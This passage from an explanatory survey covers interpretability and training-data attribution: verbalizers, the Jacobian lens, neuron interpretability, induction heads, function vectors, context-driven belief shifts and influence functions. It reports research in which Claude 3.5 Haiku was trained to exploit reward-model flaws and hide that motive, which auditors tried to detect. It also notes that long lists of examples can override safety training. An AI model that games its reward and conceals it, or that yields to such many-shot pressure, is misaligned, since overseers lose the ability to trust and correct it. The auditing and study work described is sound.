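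Interventions offer a partial answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt (the developer's instructions) implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at one token. Odd answers became more common. The description had therefore identified something that influences the choice, but Šekrst and Geld note that it could as easily be a representation of the instructions as a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

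Another worry is that a verbalizer may just reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the text, but a capable one might have guessed it from the hints. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce false descriptions. In its tests, a separate 4-billion-parameter model read the activations of larger models better than verbalizers built from those larger models did.

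NLAs helped in an auditing exercise, though most attempts still failed. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. When an NLA read a later layer instead, its output described particular quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

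The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for passages longer than about ten thousand tokens. Agents often work with longer contexts.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, gets words out of an activation with much less compute. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here record how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. Researchers compute this table at many token positions and average the results. Multiplying an activation by the average table estimates the activation's typical effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step converts that into a ranking of tokens. At a middle layer on the Dallas prompt, the lens would ideally rank "Texas" near the top, even though the model's answer is "Austin".

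Because the lens is a single multiplication, it cannot produce a made-up explanation as a verbalizer can. But it can only return tokens, and an average over many texts may be inaccurate for a particular one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

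### The dispute over neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and replacement models because neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata, who helped establish that view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it was wrong. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own parts instead of relying on an imperfect substitute.

His first piece of evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons, and now finds 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, but these neurons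 still did not mix unrelated things.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and Chris Olah had presented as the original example of superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks neurons that seem to mix features arbitrarily have usually grown by association. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

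A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

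Tigges, Kowal and colleagues later ran more detailed tests at Goodfire on another Qwen model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This was an easy test, because a description as loose as "American geography" would pass for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a harder test, the judge used a neuron's description to simulate its activity token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The paper still describes some neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

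Two weeks later, research from Anthropic's fellows programme supported much of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what activates neurons and used the Jacobian lens to read what those neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

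Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The neuron for "John" has one effect but several unrelated triggers, so knowing its effect would not be enough to predict which new inputs will activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with directions learned by training. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours when they compared a model before and after fine-tuning, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

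Goodfire's sparsity result may also depend on the model it tested, a Qwen mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) found that neurons in such models are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's dense Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a person would have far more to read for each prediction.

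The choice of text may matter even more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it predicts a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. It proposes tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and on patterns that a model can learn only from its context. Neurons that seem easy to explain on ordinary text might not seem so on these. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

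Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In an earlier round of the auditing exercise with the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku, auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's training data, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the documents that had taught the model about reward-model flaws.

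## How does text in the context change later predictions?

Pasting a news report about Ostley into a conversation changes the model's next predictions but not its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they use the term in two ways. The narrower sense is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" it will probably write "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. In the broader sense, in-context learning means that a model's predictions improve as it has more of a text to draw on. Much of the disagreement about how in-context learning works comes from researchers measuring one of these and drawing conclusions about the other.

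### Induction heads

The best understood mechanism is the induction head, which Barez and colleagues use as a case study for features, for circuits and for how models learn. Suppose the context is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, and the model has to predict what comes next. Two attention heads in different layers produce the answer C:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now records that B came before it.
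2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the final position, which holds the second B. It attends to any earlier position whose record matches the current token, and so it attends to C.
3. The induction head copies C into the residual stream at the final position, which raises the probability that C comes next.

The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. If the Ostley report mentions Tessa Varrow once, an induction head will make "Varrow" more likely the next time "Tessa" appears.

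Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning in large models. They thought the heads could also match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would let them do more than literal copying. They used the broader sense of in-context learning and measured it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A larger drop in loss means that the context improves the model's predictions more.

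In models with more than one layer, this drop grew abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It went from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. When the loss is 0.4 lower, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models after this period were better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

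Two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a vector called a key at each earlier position. In the altered models, each key was a mixture of a token's own key and the key of the token before it:

k_j(new) = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Training sets a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key at C now contains information about B without an earlier layer, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models, which had not developed much in-context learning before, now did, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence.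 They acknowledged that models might be learning to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which would make many other mechanisms possible at the same time.

### Learning without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link with a training method called Hapax. It leaves a token out of the loss if an induction head could have predicted it, meaning that the token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. A Hapax model with a billion parameters had fewer and weaker induction heads than a normally trained one, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

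The Hapax model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer rather than a copied one, such as naming capitals or translating words, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer did not appear among the examples, the Hapax model averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The Hapax model never showed the abrupt jump in Olsson's score. The experiment shows that a model can become capable of few-shot learning without first becoming good at copying, and that the jump mostly reflects copying. It doesn't show that few-shot learning is possible without induction heads, because the Hapax model still had some and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

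The evidence that models use induction heads to copy is still strong. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled these heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, predictions of synthetic sequences became no better than chance. Other components also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that disabling the MLP in the same layer could harm copying at least as much as disabling the strongest induction head. Models can also copy by other means. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying, and these models copied better with 4 induction heads than ordinary models did with 13 to 15.

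### Function vectors

An induction head cannot complete "Egypt:" with "Cairo" by literal copying, because "Cairo" is not in the context. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the network that carries the task itself. They first recorded the average output of each attention head on prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and restored the recorded output of one head at a time. A head carries information about the task if restoring its output makes the right answer more likely. Adding up the average outputs of the strongest heads gives a function vector:

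v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā_k

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, k was 10. Todd and colleagues gave the model prompts that contained a word but no examples, and added v to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures include only words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector could also override the sentence around it. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% with it.

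If function vectors drive few-shot learning, disabling the heads that produce them should reduce few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads partly serve both functions, they also ran tests that spared the heads most strongly associated with the other mechanism. Few-shot accuracy fell substantially without the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random ones. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, disabling induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models, so both groups could be right about what they measured.

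Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads. They suggested that learning to copy might help a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax models, so strong copying is probably not required.

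### Copying an example or applying a rule

When a model answers a few-shot prompt correctly, we usually can't tell from the answer whether the model copied a similar example or worked out the rule. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts for which copying and using the rule give different answers. One prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

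Of the 17 models Yang and colleagues tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not reliably predict the preference, as Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. The researchers then blocked attention from the answer to particular words in the prompt. Blocking the ending in the closest example had the larger effect in the copying models, while blocking the word "many" had the larger effect in the others. The same edit to an example can therefore affect some models' predictions much more than others'.

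Which words most influence the answer can also change during training, well before test scores improve. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the requested word overtook the closest example in its influence on the answer between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model's accuracy at choosing among four answers rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the right answer unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

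### Context as a temporary weight update

A different approach is to ask what change to the parameters would have had the same effect as the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive an exact answer. Let a be the vector that the attention layer passes to the MLP when the model receives a token on its own, and a′ the vector it passes when the context is there too. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights, W. The model gives the same output without the context if W changes by

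ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. For a small example, take W = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 3). The product is 5 with the context and 2 without it. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), so the new weights are (5, 1), and multiplying them by a gives 5. This is the smallest change to W that gives the right product. Real transformers also add the attention output directly to the residual stream, which requires an additional correction to the layer's fixed offsets.

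Dherin and colleagues checked the full version of the formula in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The output with the context matched the output with the altered weights to about one part in a million. In further tests on the same kind of problem, they fine-tuned the model on the examples from the context. The weight changes given by the formula reduced the error about as well as fine-tuning and pointed in a similar direction.

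The equivalence follows from algebra and holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself explain why trained models make good use of examples. The required change also depends on a and a′, which differ from token to token, so no single edit to the weights reproduces a document's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed edit that came close across many queries, but only in a one-layer model on the same simple problem. If this worked in large language models, a developer could replace a long prompt with a small edit to the weights.

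### Context as evidence

People can also predict the effect of a context without looking inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats each example as evidence for a hypothesis, such as "a narcissist is giving the answers in this conversation". The model's "belief" is the probability it gives to that hypothesis, as shown by its answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

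Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and each example triples them:

| Examples in the context | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 99 | 96% |

Every example is equally strong, but the first adds 2 percentage points and the fifth adds 26. If the model always gives the more probable of two answers, its answer stays the same through the first four examples and switches at the fifth. Someone who tested it with only three examples would see no sign of the switch.

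In real models later examples count for less, so tripling every time is a simplification. Bigelow and colleagues use

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the first example, and α sets how quickly further examples lose force. The switch comes when the log odds reach zero, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With the numbers in the table, that is 4.2 examples if α is 0. If α is 0.5, it is about 17.5. The full model has another term for steering, which acts like a change in the prior odds.

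The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model up to 128 examples answered in the character of a psychopath, a moral nihilist or one of three other personas, then asked whether it would say various statements. The probability of answering in character followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predictions of the switching point correlated at 0.97 with the actual point. The held-out data came from the same personas at different strengths of steering, so these tests show that the formula can extend a curve after some measurements, but not that it could predict the switching point for an entirely new persona. The formula also describes only average behaviour between two alternatives, and it doesn't explain how the network does the calculation.

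This matters for safety because a long list of examples can get a model to behave in ways that its safety training had made very unlikely. In the formula, safety training lowers b, so the model needs more examples before it switches, but it will still switch if further examples keep adding evidence.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

The celebrity test in the first section showed that a fact can have different consequences when a model reads it in context than when it trains on it, despite the comparison with weight updates. Lampinen and colleagues also compared the two using datasets of invented words, so that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not already know the answers. They either fine-tuned the model on each dataset or placed all or much of it in the context.

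| Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with 10 different openings | Reverse the comparison | Context better, by a smaller margin than in the celebrity test |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Draw the conclusion | Context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories | Reverse facts, combine them, apply them to a category with only one known fact | Context better overall, but with little advantage on the last task |

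The celebrity test offered four names, so the near-zero score after fine-tuning was far worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description. In the larger set of documents, fine-tuning alone did allow some reversals, perhaps because other facts in the data pointed to the same answer.

Learning from context had weaknesses too. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy from context fell significantly. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with context than with fine-tuning on some tests, including those that required combining facts. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, partly because longer contexts caused interference. Combining the two methods often worked better than using context alone. To do this, the researchers gave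 a model the documents in its context, had it write the inferred statements that had helped fine-tuning, and added those statements to the training data.

These results do not contradict the formula of Dherin and colleagues. In their formula, the weight change equivalent to a context is different for each token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights that the model uses for every later question.

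### Long conversations and documents

In everyday use, most of the text in a context accumulates as people talk to an assistant or have it read documents, and isn't there to teach the model anything. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a long task, and then asked again. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them over ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In others, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched these topics online, before answering 51 survey questions on politics.

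The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Reading a political text usually moved a model's answers towards the politics of that text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models' initial answers leaned progressive and had further to move. Online research had less effect than reading, perhaps because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries in the context.

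Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. These choices also shifted, but not always by the same amount as the models' stated positions. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its choices and 24.9% of its stated positions. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions mostly moved in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking a model for its opinion therefore doesn't reliably show whether a long conversation has changed what it will do.

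It was also hard to find which text caused the shifts. The researchers identified the sentences most closely related to each survey question and masked them. With conservative texts, 90% of Grok 4's answers shifted both before and after the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. These percentages come from only 30 combinations of text and question, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no consistent pattern. Still, the Grok 4 result is what one would expect if many passages each contribute a little evidence, in which case deleting sentences one at a time would explain little of the change.

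A model may be right to change its answer in response to a good argument. Geng and colleagues tested models from 2025. They measured the shifts immediately after each task, so the results do not show how long the shifts last. They raise the concern that stored memories could carry such shifts from one conversation into the next, but they did not test this.

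## How can a prediction be traced to training examples?

Measuring how a sentence in a model's context affects a prediction takes one more run of the model, with the sentence deleted. Doing the same for a training document means retraining the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Training data attribution estimates the document's effect without retraining. Many of its methods build on the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

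### The influence function

Let J(θ) be the total loss over the training set, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. Now suppose that training gives one example, z, some extra weight ε. It then minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and ends at slightly different parameters, θ*(ε). Setting ε to 1 adds a full copy of z. If z is already in the training set, setting ε to −1 removes it. The influence function is the rate at which a prediction changes as ε moves away from zero. The derivation has three steps:

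1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.
2. This is true for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative is also zero. At ε = 0 the derivative is H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*), where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. Solving for the change in the parameters gives dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
3. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example. Multiplying its gradient by the change in the parameters gives the influence score:

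influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), measures how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The minus sign is needed because training moves the parameters against the gradient. The Hessian measures curvature, or how steeply the total loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum. Where the curvature is high, even a small shift would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian keeps the shift small. The test gradient, ∇f(θ*), converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the prediction. If z has the same gradient for two parameters, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1, the second moves a hundred times as far, so predictions that depend on it change much more.

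We can check the estimate on a small regression. Fitting the line y = wx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, gives w = 8/5 = 1.6 and a Hessian of 1² + 2² = 5. At a new point, (3, 9), the line predicts 4.8, so the training gradient is −3 × (9 − 4.8) = −12.6. The influence of the new point on w is therefore 12.6/5 = 2.52 per unit of weight on that point.

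| Weight given to (3, 9) | Estimated change in w | True change in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0252 | 0.0248 |
| 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 0.9 |

At full weight the estimate puts w at 4.12, but refitting the line to all three points gives 2.5. For a weight of ε, the true change in w is 12.6ε/(5 + 9ε), while the estimated change is 12.6ε/5. The estimate leaves out the 9ε, which is the curvature that the new point adds. This omission matters little if ε is small or if there is a lot of other data. With a thousand copies of each original point, adding one full copy of (3, 9) would change w by 0.002515, and the estimated change would be 0.00252.

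The estimated effect of an example on a prediction can even have the wrong sign. At a test point (4, 8), the original line has a loss of 1.28 and a gradient of −6.4, so the influence of (3, 9) on this loss is −16.1. At a weight of 0.01, the estimated fall in loss is 0.161 and the actual fall is 0.154. At full weight, the estimated fall is 16.1, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative. The loss actually rises to 2, because the refitted line overshoots the test point. An influence score is therefore reliable for a small change in an example's weight but may be badly wrong for a large one.

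### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training has reached it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain why neither is usually true of neural networks. Many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. H has no inverse because the curvature in those directions is zero. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero and some of the curvature may be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the classical formula as undefined under these conditions.

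Researchers therefore use a modified version:

−∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Here θˢ stands for the parameters when training stopped. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θˢ. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

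Bae and colleagues, who found that influence estimates agree poorly with retraining, also worked out what the modified formula does estimate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimise

Σ D_i(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

for each value of ε. D_i is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the existing model's prediction. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one, and the correct label drops out. The last term penalises any movement of the parameters. When ε is zero, the best choice is to leave the model as it is, however early training stopped. The derivation then works as before, with G + λI in place of H. The score therefore estimates what happens when z gets slightly more or less weight while the model's other predictions stay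 as close as possible to what they were.

Unlike the proximal Bregman response, retraining from scratch starts from random parameters, has no penalty for moving away from the existing ones, and may keep improving the fit to other examples if the original training stopped early. For most of the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the actual errors from extrapolating a rate of change and approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller than the effects of these differences. Across five small image networks, the estimates had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with retraining from scratch, but between 0.81 and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response.

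How useful an influence score is depends on what someone wants to know. Bae and colleagues point out that when a partly trained network is retrained without one example, much of the change may come from the longer training. An influence score leaves out the effect of longer training, so it is arguably more useful for finding mislabelled examples. But because it holds the model's other predictions in place, it also leaves out large reorganisations of the network. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. If a group of documents had triggered the sudden appearance of induction heads, those documents' influence scores would probably not show it.

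Scores for groups of examples have a related weakness because they are sums of individual scores. Each of the hundred Ostley reports might have a very small score, so the sum could also be small even though the model depends on the reports as a group. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, the error from extrapolating rose sharply as they removed more examples.

### Making the inverse affordable

The matrix G has a row and a column for every parameter. For the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied, which has 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang had used an algorithm called LiSSA, which estimates the product of the inverse of G and a gradient without writing out the matrix. LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be rerun for every new prediction.

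Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works as follows:

1. Ignore any curvature between different layers, so that each layer has a separate, smaller matrix.
2. Split this matrix into two. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output k is a_j × s_k, where a_j is the activation at the input and s_k is the gradient at the output. Each entry of the matrix is an average of products of two such gradients, such as a_j s_k × a_l s_m. If the activations are independent of the output gradients, this equals the average of a_j a_l times the average of s_k s_m. Two small tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, then contain everything.
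3. Find the main directions, or eigenvectors, of each table. Measure the actual curvature along each combination of directions, and use it to replace the value that follows from assuming independence.
4. Add λ to each of these curvatures and divide by the result.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The two tables have 17 million entries in total, and the corrected curvatures add 4 million. Researchers compute these once per model. Each new prediction then needs only some matrix multiplications. The estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's.

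Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to the MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed, so the scores leave out any influence that passes through changes to the attention heads. Because the method treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum of contributions from each layer. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the score can be divided among a document's tokens. But a token's share isn't the effect of deleting that token, because its gradient also depends on the rest of the text.

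Even if the inverse takes little compute, tracing a prediction still requires computing a gradient for every training document that might have influenced it. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut is to select 10,000 candidates that share distinctive words with the model's answer, but this misses documents that express related ideas in different words. The other is to compute each training gradient once and compare it with the gradients of many predictions. Grosse and colleagues compressed the prediction gradients so that hundreds of them fit in memory, and scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments, which was still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

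Later software handles the gradients more efficiently. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a layer's gradient can be represented exactly either as the full table of values or as the activations and output gradients that produce it. For the layer above and a text of 512 tokens, the full table has 4 million numbers and the other form about 2.6 million. The software estimates which form needs fewer computing resources for each layer and operation. It ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, and was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Each run in the speed tests scored only 512 training sequences, so searching a whole pretraining set would still require very large computing resources.

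### Retraining on many subsets

Leave-one-out retraining requires a separate training run for each example, which means 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Researchers would also have to repeat each run several times to separate the effect of one photograph from random variation between runs.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, made better use of retraining by leaving out many examples at once. They trained networks on random subsets of the data and recorded how strongly each network preferred the correct label for a given test image. They then fitted a linear model to these results and used its weight for each training example as that example's score. ContextCite later used the same kind of linear model to score the sentences in a context, but it takes only one run of the language model to test each new context, while each new training subset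 takes a complete training run.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each using a random half of the training data. Training one network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 a day. They used the same networks to compute scores for every test image.

The fitted models predicted the results of training on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. However, they describe the average result of a training procedure, not the particular network someone is using. Developers also cannot use them for large language models, which take too much computation to train thousands of times.

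Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, looked for a way to get similar scores from a handful of trained models. They started from logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximation to leave-one-out retraining, the one-step Newton estimate. It resembles the influence function but also accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed. In the regression above, the equivalent correction makes the estimate exact. When all three points are in the fit, the influence function estimates that removing (3, 9) would lower w by 4.5/14 = 0.32. Dividing this by 1 − 9/14 gives the true change, 0.9.

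To apply the approximation to a neural network, TRAK first replaces the network with a linear model near its trained parameters:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

The gradient ∇f(z; θ*) now takes the place of the input x in an ordinary regression. It has one entry per network parameter, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the similarities between examples. Finally, TRAK averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance. On CIFAR-10 and a text classification task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Training even a few extra models is still expensive for a company whose model took months to train.

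### Following the training run

Other methods look at what happened during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up the changes in the test loss at the steps that used a particular example. Suppose the step at time t uses only the example z, with step size η, so that the parameters change by −η ∇L(z, θ_t). For a small step, the change in the test loss is roughly the test gradient times the change in the parameters:

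L(z_test, θ_{t+1}) − L(z_test, θ_t) ≈ −η ∇L(z_test, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

If both examples pull the parameters in similar directions, the product of the two gradients is positive and training on z lowers the test loss. In the regression at w = 1.6, the gradients are −12.6 for the training point (3, 9) and −6.4 for the test point (4, 8), and their product is 80.6. A step of size 0.001 on (3, 9) should therefore lower the test loss by 0.001 × 80.6 = 0.081. The actual decrease is 0.079.

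Real training averages the gradients of many examples at each step and often uses more complicated update rules. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) therefore calls the assumptions behind the ideal version unrealistic. In practice, TracIn computes the product at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the step size and adds them up. It needs no inverse and is simple to program, but it misses what happens between checkpoints.

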